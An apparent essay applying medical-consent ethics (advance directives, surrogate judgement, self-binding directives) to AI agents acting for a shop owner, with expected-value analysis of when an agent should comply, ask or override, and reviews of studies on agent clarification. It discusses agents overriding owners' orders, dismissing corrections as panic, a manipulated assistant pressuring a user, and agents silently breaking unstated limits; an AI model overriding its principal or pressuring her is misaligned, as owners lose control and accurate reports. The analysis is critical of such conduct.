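Doctors and agents both tend to know more than the people they serve about how to reach a goal, but less about what those people's goals are. Both can get their way by choosing what to mention. The medical rules on disclosure therefore apply well to agents, but the rest of medical ethics depends on facts about doctors that aren't true of most agents.

Judges base medical consent on a person's right to control her own body, so an operation without consent is an assault even if it succeeds. Changing a shop's prices without the owner's consent isn't an assault, and her claim to decide rests on owning the shop. That claim is easier to limit than a patient's. The state can forbid her to mislead customers, but it can't make a capable adult have an amputation. The case for overriding her is also weaker, though, because she stands to lose $500 a week and C stood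 to lose his life. A robot that lifts a disabled person out of bed is much more like a doctor than the shop's agent is, because it acts on the person's body.

The UK Supreme Court allows doctors to withhold a risk from a patient if they reasonably believe that disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health. That exception relies on doctors being trained and accountable for how they use it. A regulator can take away their licence, and patients can sue them for negligence. An AI agent has no licence to lose, so its developer should be very reluctant to let it keep facts from its owner for her own good.

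Doctors usually meet their patients, and Thorpe heard C's case at C's bedside. In Re T, the judges set aside the refusal of a transfusion partly because the patient's mother, a Jehovah's Witness, had put her under undue influence. An agent that receives a typed order may not know whether its owner is exhausted, drunk or being pressured by someone. It may have months of her messages from which to judge her competence, but Talukdar argues that probing people's capacity without their knowledge can breach their privacy, although he would let doctors do it in some cases. An agent that secretly scored its owner's state of mind would be doing this constantly. It would do better to presume that she is capable and ask her openly what she expects the discount to cost.

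A right to refuse an operation, as in Bob's case, doesn't necessarily include a right to demand one. C's surgeon could respect his refusal by leaving his leg alone. If the agent proposes to end the discount and the owner says no, her answer is like C's refusal, but her original order to run the discount is more like a request for treatment. If the agent declines that order, the owner may have no other agent that can operate her till, whereas a patient whose surgeon declines can look for another surgeon.

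She also can't consent to everything her agent does the way a patient consents to a single operation, because the agent may make hundreds of small changes a week, too many for her to approve one by one. The British test for disclosure is a better model. The agent can reorder umbrellas without telling her, but it should tell her before it does anything that a reasonable shopkeeper, or she in particular, would want to know about, such as changing a price that brings her regulars in.

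## What if the principal cannot be asked, or once wanted something else?

Informed consent needs a patient who is able to give it. Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when an important decision about their treatment comes up, as Funer and Hempeler report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026). Someone else then has to decide, and medical ethics gives that person a widely accepted order to follow:

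- **The patient's own instructions.** If she said in advance what she wanted, ideally in a document known as an advance directive, her instructions come first.
- **Substituted judgement.** If she left no instructions that fit, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides as she would have decided, going by her values, remarks and earlier choices.
- **Best interests.** If nobody knows enough about her to do that, the surrogate chooses what would benefit her most, judged by what a reasonable person would want.

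Not every country follows this order. In Singapore, doctors deciding whether to resuscitate a patient have no legal duty to follow her advance plan and must consider her best interests, according to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025).

Substituted judgement and best interests can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the shop owner is unconscious in hospital, and a café owner she can't stand offers $2,000 to rent her back room for a month. Taking the money is probably in her best interests, but she would have refused it, so an agent using substituted judgement would refuse too. If the offer will still be open when she wakes up, the agent should leave the decision to her, though doctors often can't wait until a patient is able to decide.

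Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for putting the patient's own instructions first. The first is that her instructions are better evidence of what she would choose than anything a surrogate can infer. The second is that they have an authority that substituted judgement, which relies only on evidence, does not. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary", meaning that a person who writes one is making a decision. In the same way, a will gives a dead woman's house to somebody rather than helping a court guess who she would have liked to have it.

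### How well other people guess

Researchers have tested surrogates by asking patients what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asking their surrogates to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

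Surrogates were no more accurate when patients had chosen them than when the law had assigned them, and discussing treatment with the patient beforehand made no difference. Several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates. Accuracy in real decisions may be lower than 68%, because relatives in these studies weren't deciding under stress and in grief.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that uses no information about the individual patient. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise don't. In the situations where the two could be compared, most of which were fairly easy, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. But the rule is wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive in a permanent coma. Similarly, an agent that assumed all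 shop owners want profit might be right about most of them, but would be wrong about every owner who keeps a discount for her regulars.

Even doctors who have just advised a patient may not know what he cares about. In *Mind the gap*, Tentori, Pighin and colleagues (2018) asked 20 men with newly diagnosed prostate cancer to rate the importance of eight features of treatment, such as effectiveness, duration and the risk of permanent erectile dysfunction. Ten urologists, who had already recommended treatments to these men, estimated their ratings. So did ten architects, who had never met the men and knew only their ages and the diagnosis.

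The researchers scored how well each estimate matched the patient's order of priorities, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The urologists averaged 0.33 and the architects 0.29, a difference that could be due to chance. A score of 0.33 means that about two-thirds of the pairs of features were in the right order, compared with half by guessing. With only 20 patients, the study could have missed a modest advantage for the urologists. Even so, they probably knew too little about their patients' priorities to fit their recommendations to them.

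Surrogates are right about what patients want only 68% of the time, so an agent that feels sure of its principal's goal should worry that it is wrong. On the earlier figures, ending the discount against the shop owner's order helps her on average only if the agent has more than a 75% chance of being right about what she wants.

The agent may be better than a husband or a urologist at predicting what she wants, since it has months of her messages and remembers all of them. It could test this while it can still ask her, by writing down how it expects her to answer twenty questions about the shop, asking her those questions, and counting how many it got right. Until it has done something like this, its 99% confidence deserves little weight.

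### Predicting a patient with a machine

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate what a patient wants from surveys of people similar in characteristics such as age, sex and religion. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (*NEJM AI*, 2025) presented the first version built with machine learning. It used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their hearts stopped. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three versions of the model, including one that used only demographic data, did better than the participants' partners.

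Critics of the original proposal objected that a patient is not a sample of her age group, and that respecting her means going by her own reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different design to meet this objection. Developers would fine-tune a large language model, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of texts, here one person's emails, posts, medical records, shopping history and answers to questionnaires. They could give some of these more weight, for example by running the medical records through training more often than the shopping history.

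Their example is S, a woman of 26 in a persistent vegetative state who left no directive. Her husband and her parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A model based on surveys might predict that most women like her would not, while one trained on her own writing might predict that she would. The latter would also estimate how strongly she would feel about it and whom she would want to decide. Her preferred decision-maker matters because some people may want a daughter to decide for them even if she would guess their wishes wrong and a computer would guess them right.

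Nobody had finished and formally tested such a model by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). The nearest evidence comes from other designs. Their paper cites a study in which a language model given interviews with people predicted their attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. Sim and colleagues had 15 people train an agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to make resuscitation decisions for them in five imagined illnesses, and the people agreed with its decisions 86.7% of the time. Both figures are higher than the 68% for surrogates, but the studies asked different questions, so the figures don't show that a machine would do better than a relative at the same task.

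The average may also hide poor predictions for the people who matter most here. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note that earlier models such as GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of average patients' choices when trained on data in which people wanted much the same things. It was unclear whether the models could predict the choices of individuals whose preferences differed.

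Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised patient preference predictor (P4) fails even on its own terms. If S once wrote about life support, her family can read her words and see when she wrote them and whether she was joking. Fine-tuning loses all of this. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model uses patterns from the general population but still answers in her style, so her family may mistake a guess for her opinion. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that finds the patient's own statements for and against a treatment and shows them word for word.

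The argument is a good one, but it passes quickly over people who left many faint clues and no clear statement. A hundred remarks about independence, pain and hospitals might add up to something that no single remark would show. For an agent, though, the search tool has an advantage that doesn't depend on accuracy. "You wrote in March that you like having the regulars here" is something the shop owner can check and correct. "I am 91% sure you would keep the discount" isn't.

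Funer and Hempeler object instead that even a nearly perfect prediction of what S would have chosen is not a choice that S made. They would rather use AI to help people write directives while they still can. Earp and colleagues accept that a directive should come first and want the predictor for patients who didn't leave one, so the two sides differ mainly about where the effort should go. Earp and colleagues also welcome a suggestion from their critics that the model draft a directive for the person to correct and approve before she falls ill. This would serve both sides, and her approval would make the directive her own decision.

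Earp and colleagues also point out that nobody can fully check any method of deciding for incapacitated patients, human or machine. The patient can't confirm the answer at the time, and she may die without ever doing so. If she recovers, she may have changed so much that her answer no longer shows what she would have said before. They conclude that a fair test must compare predictors with relatives on questions that healthy people can answer. That seems right, although it leaves out anyone whose wishes illness would have changed. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that most people's end-of-life preferences stay stable, but about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably.

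### Consenting now to what you will refuse later

Some patients know roughly how they will change. A person with bipolar disorder may have learned from several manic episodes that in another she will feel wonderful, spend her savings and refuse to go into hospital. In a self-binding directive, she agrees while well to compulsory treatment if she becomes manic again. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore him when he begged for release.

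The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) sets out its conditions. The patient must be at least 16, and an independent doctor must confirm that she has capacity. She writes the directive with the professional treating her. It must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment, the treatment itself, the longest it may last, and the conditions for ending it. German law doesn't let patients set their own conditions for compulsory treatment. In England and Wales, a patient can ask in advance for an assessment and admission, but two doctors and a specialist social worker must still agree that she needs to be in hospital.

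In a Dutch interview study also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) spoke to seven patients with a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most of the patients and professionals saw greater autonomy as the main benefit, even though the directives authorise force. The patients reasoned that somebody would treat them by force anyway if they became ill enough, and the directive let them choose the hospital and the drugs. It also let doctors step in sooner. One patient explained that she never became dangerous enough to meet the ordinary legal test for admission, so without a directive nobody could have admitted her.

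Most of the problems they described were practical. One woman had asked in her directive for medication as soon as she was admitted, but the ward didn't hear about the directive for a week. Getting a court's permission can take over four weeks, while a crisis can develop in days. It was also hard to tell when a directive applied. One patient's directive included the words "a bit of excitement is still okay", and she admitted that it was hard to judge where normal excitement ended. Another patient's sister noticed the signs and rang the clinic. Staff told her they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister had been right.

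Hardly any interviewees raised the philosophers' worry that an earlier self has no right to bind a later one. But van Melle and colleagues warn that their interviews probably overstate support, because people who object to self-binding don't usually sign such a directive. In a survey they cite of a broader group, 69% of 932 people with bipolar disorder favoured having a self-binding clause.

Scholten and colleagues note that doctors may not overrule a refusal from a patient who still has capacity. Better administration won't remove this obstacle, because a directive is most useful if it takes effect at the first signs of illness, when the patient is most likely to still have capacity.

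### The earlier self and the present one

A manic patient usually recovers and can say whether she is glad of what was done. A patient with advanced dementia doesn't recover, so the dispute over whose wishes count is sharper. Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described a real patient named Margo who had Alzheimer's disease and seemed very happy. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to suppose that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's. She might now have pneumonia, for example, which antibiotics would cure.

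Dworkin thought Margo's doctors should follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, in having pleasant rather than unpleasant experiences, from critical interests, in living a life that is good by one's own standards. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* explains that the two can conflict, since keeping up a friendship or finishing a project may be painful but still give a life meaning. Margo's pleasure in her days is an experiential interest, while her earlier wish not to spend the end of her life with dementia was a critical one.

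*Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* presents Dworkin's argument that following the document is better for Margo in three steps. First, Margo still has critical interests, although she can no longer think about her life as a whole. Second, the only sound judgement of those interests is the one she made when she could. Third, critical interests matter more to how well a life goes than experiential ones. Dworkin also argued from autonomy. We let people smoke even when they know it is bad for them, which suggests that we respect their choices for some reason other than the good results. He thought the reason was that people have a claim to shape their own lives, including their last years.

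The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser would treat the pneumonia. She argues that doctors should look at the interests the patient has now. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* reports her view that dignity and privacy, which matter a great deal to most competent adults, may mean nothing to someone with severe dementia. Letting Margo die to protect her dignity and privacy would take away a life she enjoys to satisfy a concern she no longer has.

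Much depends on whether an interest can outlast a person's ability to care about it. People commonly think it can, since they keep promises to the dead. But Dresser's position is hard to reject when a nurse would have to withhold antibiotics from a cheerful woman. Neither argument gives a wish priority just because it came earlier. Dworkin's argument depends on Margo having lost the ability to judge her life as a whole. If she still had that ability and had changed her mind, her new decision would replace the old one.

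*The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* (Wilkinson, 2023) builds on the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that what matters in a person's survival is the continuity of memory, character and ways of thinking, which comes in degrees. A self in the distant future may be so weakly connected to the present one that harming it is rather like harming somebody else. Wilkinson concludes that where the connection is weak, others should prevent people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to another person. He calls this principle identity-relative paternalism.

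Wilkinson gives the example of John, who made decisions in his twenties by rolling dice. Because of one roll, he registered a refusal of resuscitation. He gave up the dice long ago but never cancelled the refusal. At 50, in good health, he collapses at a party. If John's husband rolled a die and then told the guests not to call an ambulance, nobody would obey him. Wilkinson suggests that John's younger self doesn't have a much better claim to be obeyed than the husband does.

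This implies that a self-binding instruction loses force as its author changes. It is more permissive about paternalism in general, though Wilkinson accepts that it won't always justify stepping in. An agent would be a poor judge of when it does, because it would have to predict what the shop owner will be like in twenty years, and even people who know her well have trouble predicting what she would want tomorrow.

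### "Do not let me sell in a panic"

Suppose an agent manages $40,000 in shares for the owner. On a calm day in March, she tells it, "Do not let me sell in a panic." In October the market falls by a quarter, and she orders it to sell everything.

If the shop owner's wishes are only evidence of what is good for her, the agent can weigh her March instruction against her October order and act on whichever seems the better guide. If her wishes have authority, both count as her decisions, and the later one normally prevails, because otherwise people could never change their minds. A psychiatric patient's earlier decision can prevail over a later one when the patient has since lost capacity. The shop owner is frightened, but she can still understand what selling means, weigh it and say what she wants.

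*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) applies the story of Ulysses to AI systems. It argues that a system must let people revise its instructions but shouldn't honour every request to do so, since refusing can protect someone whose later self is predictably "captured" by the situation. But the agent then decides who counts as captured, and if it is sure of its own judgement, it could dismiss any correction as panic. So the March instruction shouldn't cover orders to stop or correct the agent, and it shouldn't depend on the agent's opinion of her state of mind.

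What she can reasonably do in March is set a procedure for her own later orders. She keeps the right to sell, but under certain conditions she has to confirm the order after a delay. The Dutch conditions adapt well to this:

| What Dutch law asks of a directive | What the owner's instruction could say |
|---|---|
| The patient has capacity and writes it with a professional, and an independent doctor confirms her capacity | She writes it herself on a calm day, after seeing how it would have worked in past crashes, and someone with no stake in her investments reads it |
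| It describes the circumstances | It applies if the market has fallen by more than 20% in a month and she orders the sale of more than half her shares |
| It specifies the treatment | The agent holds the order and reminds her of what she wrote |
| It sets a maximum duration | After seven days the agent sells, if she still wants to |
| It says when compulsion must end | The delay ends at once if a person she has named agrees that she should sell |

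A delay also requires much less certainty that she is panicking than a refusal does. Suppose a panic sale would cost her $4,000 on average, and that panic passes within a week. If she has a good reason to sell, such as a tax bill, a week's delay costs her $600. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance that she is panicking is above about 13%. If a flat refusal would cost her $8,000 when she has a good reason, it is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 67%. She can do this calculation herself in March, so the agent doesn't have to estimate in October how frightened she is.

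Revocation is the hardest part to write, because the instruction has to withstand a quick change of mind in October without letting her past self control part of her life permanently. American states have chosen different defaults for psychiatric patients. In Washington State, according to the Washington State Legislature, a patient can't revoke a mental health directive while incapacitated unless the directive says she can. A Hawaii Senate text describes the opposite default in a 2023 model law, under which a patient can revoke her directive during a psychiatric episode unless she has added a "Ulysses clause" to prevent it. The model law's default suits an agent better, because a capable adult should be bound only as far as she has expressly asked to be. She could let herself cancel the instruction immediately in ordinary times and with a seven-day delay during a crash.

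She should also keep her own access to the account, so that the delay never overrides her and a badly written instruction can't trap her money before anyone fixes it.

Van Melle and colleagues recommend that patients and professionals review and update a directive together after each use. The agent could do the same once the market has settled, by asking the owner whether she is glad it waited and whether she wants to keep the rule. Even if she never triggers the delay, the agent should ask whether she wants to renew the rule, perhaps once a year, and let it lapse if she doesn't, a policy that would have ended John's refusal of resuscitation decades before the party.

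## When should the agent ask, and what should it say?

An owner who puts a seven-day delay on her own panic sales has told her agent exactly when to ask her again. Most instructions don't specify when to ask, so the agent has to judge whether getting an answer is worth interrupting the owner.

### What an answer is worth

In the off-switch example, ending the discount gained the owner $500 a week if she cared only about profit and cost her $1,500 if she valued her regulars. Let p be the probability that she cares only about profit, which would make the discount a mistake. If the agent consults her, she reads the figures and gives the right answer, but her answer is no longer free, because it takes time that she values at $20. Over one week, the options compare like this:

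| Option | Expected value | p = 0.02 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Consult her | 500p − 20 | −$10 | $230 | $380 | $475 |
| Override | 2,000p − 1,500 | −$1,460 | −$500 | $100 | $480 |

Consulting her is better than complying if p, the probability that she is mistaken, is above 0.04, and better than overriding her if p is below about 0.987. An agent that is 98% sure she is mistaken should therefore still consult her.

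The value of information is how much better the agent can expect its decision to turn out if it gets an answer first. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it for a question q as

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b is the agent's current beliefs, V(b) is the expected value of its best action given those beliefs, y is a possible answer, and b_y is what the agent would believe after hearing y. The agent subtracts the cost of asking from the value of each question's information, asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a net value above zero. In the shop example, the value of information peaks at $375 when p is 0.75, where complying and overriding have equal expected value. It is still $30 when p is 0.98.

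The stakes matter as much as the uncertainty. If the agent is choosing between two brands of till roll, with a hundredth of the money at stake, her answer is never worth more than $3.75, so the agent should pick one without asking. An agent that followed a rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" would get both decisions wrong.

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probabilities themselves in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence threshold in 18 of 20 conditions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method for eight mostly newer models doing customer service. But agents using it there took up slightly more of users' attention than agents allowed to ask freely, and completed slightly less of the work.

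An agent that hasn't considered the regulars sets p to 1 and calculates that asking would waste $20. It therefore doesn't ask when the owner most needs it to. This is a reason to have the agent report large losses regardless of the formula's result.

The upper threshold exists only if her order is just evidence. If her order has authority, the agent can use the calculation only to decide whether showing her the figures is worth her time.

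*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes the same pair of thresholds in LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated from an email the probability that its reader wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was in the middle range, and filled in an appointment when it was high. Users could set both thresholds. Horvitz also stressed that an interruption is more disruptive when someone is absorbed in other work. If a question costs the shop owner $200 during the Saturday rush, consulting her is best only for p between 0.4 and about 0.87. The agent should usually wait to ask until the shop closes, when the range is wide again.

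### Waiting, small decisions and trials

Consulting the owner is less valuable when she is slow to reply. Suppose she won't see the message for three days and the discount runs in the meantime. Over one week, consulting her is then worth about 286p − 20, and overriding looks better once p exceeds about 0.86. But if the decision will stand for ten weeks, three lost days hardly matter, and consulting is best until p reaches about 0.985. So a slow reply is rarely a good reason to decide a lasting question without her, though it is a better one when most of the damage would happen before she could answer.

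When decisions are small and frequent, asking about each one can cost more than it saves. Suppose the agent makes 200 decisions a week, each with a 5% chance of a mistake that would cost her $30. Asking about one saves her at most $1.50 on average. If each question takes $2 of her time, asking about all 200 costs $400 and saves at most $300. A weekly summary that takes $20 of her time could save nearly all of that $300, provided she reads it and the mistakes can still be fixed by then. The agent could also ask once for a rule, such as permission to reorder anything under $50.

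A trial is most useful when the owner doesn't yet know the answer. She may never have had a quiet shop for long enough to find out whether she minds. Suppose p is 0.8, the decision will stand for ten weeks, and she would guess her own preference correctly 70% of the time. Acting on her guess is worth $1,880 after subtracting the $20. If she agrees to one week without the discount and knows her preference afterwards, the ten-week total rises to $3,680.

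That assumes the week can be undone. The agent can put the price back on Monday, but the regulars may have found another shop by then. If they never return, the trial is worth only $980, less than acting on her guess. An agent that tracks only sales would call this trial reversible because its records don't show the loss of regulars, which it can't reverse. The agent should therefore ask her what a trial might damage before proposing one.

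LookOut had an option of this kind that carried almost no risk. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

### Clarifying and disclosing

"Did you mean permanently, or until the end of the month?" is a clarifying question. The owner knows the answer, the agent doesn't, and she can settle it with a single word.

The owner's order to keep the discount is clear, but the agent has evidence she lacks, so it usually needs to disclose that evidence before asking her to confirm. If it asks only "Are you sure you want to keep the discount?", an owner who believes the discount raises profit will say yes, and neither of them will have learned anything.

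A useful disclosure might read:

> I've made the 20% discount permanent, as you asked. In a typical week the shop has made about $1,500 with the discount and $2,000 without it. I'm fairly sure the discount lowers profit, though part of the gap may come from which weeks you ran it. I only have sales records, so I can't see other things you may like about the discount, such as who comes in. I can keep it, end it, or try four weeks with it and four without. I'll keep it unless you tell me otherwise.

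The agent should tell her what it observed, how sure it is, what its data omit and what she can do next. Its confidence is the easiest of these to get wrong, because it involves two probabilities. The agent may be 95% sure that the discount lowers profit and still have little idea whether she is making a mistake. If it tells her "I'm 95% sure this is wrong", it overstates its confidence that she is making a mistake.

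Mentioning the gap in the data also helps the owner fill it. If the agent sends only a profit comparison, she may assume it has already taken her regulars into account. Reading "I can't see who comes in" gives her an obvious opening to mention them.

The agent in this example complies before reporting because a short delay would do her little harm and she can change the price back. For an order that would be expensive to reverse, such as signing a ten-year lease, the agent should send the same kind of message before acting.

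### When a question turns into pressure

A question can be loaded even when its facts are accurate. "Do you really want to throw away $26,000 a year?" uses the right figure, but it leaves out the regulars and makes "yes" an embarrassing answer. Listing the discount last, or making her fill in a form to keep it, would also push her toward dropping it without any false statement.

Pressure can also build over a conversation. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) gives an example in which an outside company has manipulated an assistant into asking a user for permission to publish a quotation. The user wants to refuse, and using the organisation's name would need a director's approval. The assistant uses this to argue for attributing the quotation to the user personally, which it says would avoid the approval. The user opposed the marketing altogether, but has to reject this proposal too because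 the assistant answered an objection without accepting the refusal.

The shop's agent could do this with good intentions. When the owner says she likes having her regulars around, it might suggest a loyalty card that would bring them in at full price. The suggestion is helpful the first time, because she may not have thought of it. But if the agent has a new proposal for every reason she gives, it has stopped trying to find out what she wants. Repeated requests also make her agreement weaker evidence of what she wants. Suppose that each time the agent asks, there is a 10% chance she gives in because she is tired of the subject. After ten requests, the chance that she has said yes at least once is about 65%, even if she never changed her mind. The agent should raise the subject again when it has new evidence or the stakes have changed, not because it didn't like her answer.

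*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes that disclosing a bias may not be enough to remove the effects of biased advice and sometimes backfires, and that a user may recognise manipulation and follow the advice anyway. So an agent whose developer earns a share of the shop's profit should tell the owner that, but its message should also be fair without the warning.

### Questions that nobody reads

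Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

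An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. That share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to care. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to explain by anything other than the number of prompts or tiredness.

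People paid more attention to bigger questions. When Claude Code asked users to approve a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time. But plans take effort to read. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate to agents, paraphrases a user who spent a long time reviewing a plan because it kept proposing unnecessary components, such as a new email service when one already existed.

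Asking the owner can be worse than not asking if she approves proposals without reading them. Suppose the agent proposes ending the discount when p is only 0.3. If she always reads the message, asking is worth $130. But each time she approves without reading, the agent in effect overrides her with her apparent consent, at an expected loss of $900. If she does this more than about one time in eight, she would be better off if the agent never asked.

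The wording can remove most of this danger. If the message ends with "I'll keep it unless you tell me otherwise", an owner who doesn't reply keeps what she ordered and loses at most the $20.

### How well agents ask about missing information

Most experiments on asking remove something from an instruction and test whether the agent notices. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete versions of office, coding and tool-use tasks by deleting details of the goal, constraints, inputs or context. They ran agents on each version to find out whether the deletion mattered, then gave the agents a simulated user to consult.

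On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task at least once in three attempts when it had all the details. When details were missing, it succeeded at 47% of the tasks, and at 78% if it could ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of these trials and gained 32 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained just as much while asking in 73%, and it gained more than twice as much per question. On the coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Vague wording could be more dangerous than a missing detail, because when a task used a phrase like "the file", agents often guessed its meaning confidently and wrongly.

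The agents asked fewer questions when the user seemed less available. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 trials. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124. It completed less of the work with the busy executive, but each question helped more.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied timing in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. In more than 6,000 runs on 84 of these incomplete tasks, they supplied the missing detail after the agent had done 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the work. On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal at 10% raised the success rate from 40% to 78%. Learning it at 30% lost about three-quarters of that gain, and learning it at 70% lost all of it. Information about inputs, such as which file to use, kept some value until about halfway. When it arrived at 90%, agents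 did worse than if they had never received it. Some of these averages come from only a few tasks, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

In 300 further sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Claude's came 50% of the way through, far too late for a question about the goal. An agent redesigning a shop's prices should therefore ask what counts as success before it changes any of them. Disclosure may have to come later, since the agent may need weeks of sales before it has anything to disclose.

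These models date from 2025, but newer ones have similar trouble. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through simulated household, science and shopping tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They kept the history and told the agents they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6 Sol kept acting in 81% of responses in the household tasks, 37% in the science tasks and 95% in the shopping tasks. Four other models also kept acting, most more often.

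In household situations, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time when what had just happened suggested an obvious next step, compared with 28.9% when it still had a choice to make. An agent holding a book beside a shelf tends to put the book on the shelf, whether or not anyone wants it there. Similarly, an agent that has just compared a shop's prices with a rival's may go on to change the shop's prices.

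In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how the type of gap matters. They wrote one complete version and six unclear or incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the software that manages an agent's tools and memory), for 20,160 runs in total.

| What was unclear or missing | Main effect, compared with complete instructions |
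|---|---|
| The goal | Agents finished the task less often, by 57 percentage points |
| The context | Agents used about 67,000 more tokens (pieces of text) per run, with no gain in success |
| The constraints | Agents finished almost as often (2 points less), but kept within the intended limits 73 points less often |

The last row is the worrying one for the shop. An agent that doesn't know what to produce tends to get stuck and may then ask, but one that doesn't know about a limit can break it and finish the job without any sign of trouble. Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by substituting results from the complete versions. They estimated that answers would have rescued much of the unfinished work but left most of the broken limits unfixed. The owner's regulars are like one of those unstated limits, because an agent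 that had never heard of them could end the discount and think the job was complete.

Asking is also not enough if the agent stops too soon. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), 14 models talked to simulated users who began with vague requests, such as wanting "something to keep him busy" when they meant a particular toy digger. Each model then had to pick the intended task from 15 candidates. The models' average accuracy was 22% to 32% across shopping, professional work and coding, while people in the same position reached 48%. GPT-5.4 typically settled on an answer after one or two turns. The models ran with little or no extended reasoning, so these scores may understate what they can do.

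### Teaching agents to ask

One fix is to cap the number of questions. Zhang and colleagues limited agents to between one and three questions per customer-service task. This cut the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they had earned with unlimited questions. The measure of demand counted every question and gave extra weight to those that were hard to read or not worth asking. A question was rated worth asking if the answer wasn't already in the conversation, the agent couldn't look it up, the task needed it, and the user could supply it.

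For the same amount of user attention, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much from their questions as any of the six other models. Asking more often didn't predict gaining more. Having the agent check each planned question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the attention required by another 13%, with little loss of reward.

A developer can also train the skill directly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, present CIGAsk, which adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer. The first rewards a good question:

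gain = log P(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

A fixed copy of the model supplies both probabilities, so the scoring doesn't change as the agent learns. The second reward teaches the agent when to ask. The agent gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. It gets nothing extra for answering a clear request directly.

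Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way, and on questions about financial tables it asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. When they only prompted the same model to choose between asking and answering, it asked more often on clear requests (41%) than on ambiguous ones (33%). The trained model's answers also matched the correct ones more closely, scoring 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.481 for the prompted model.

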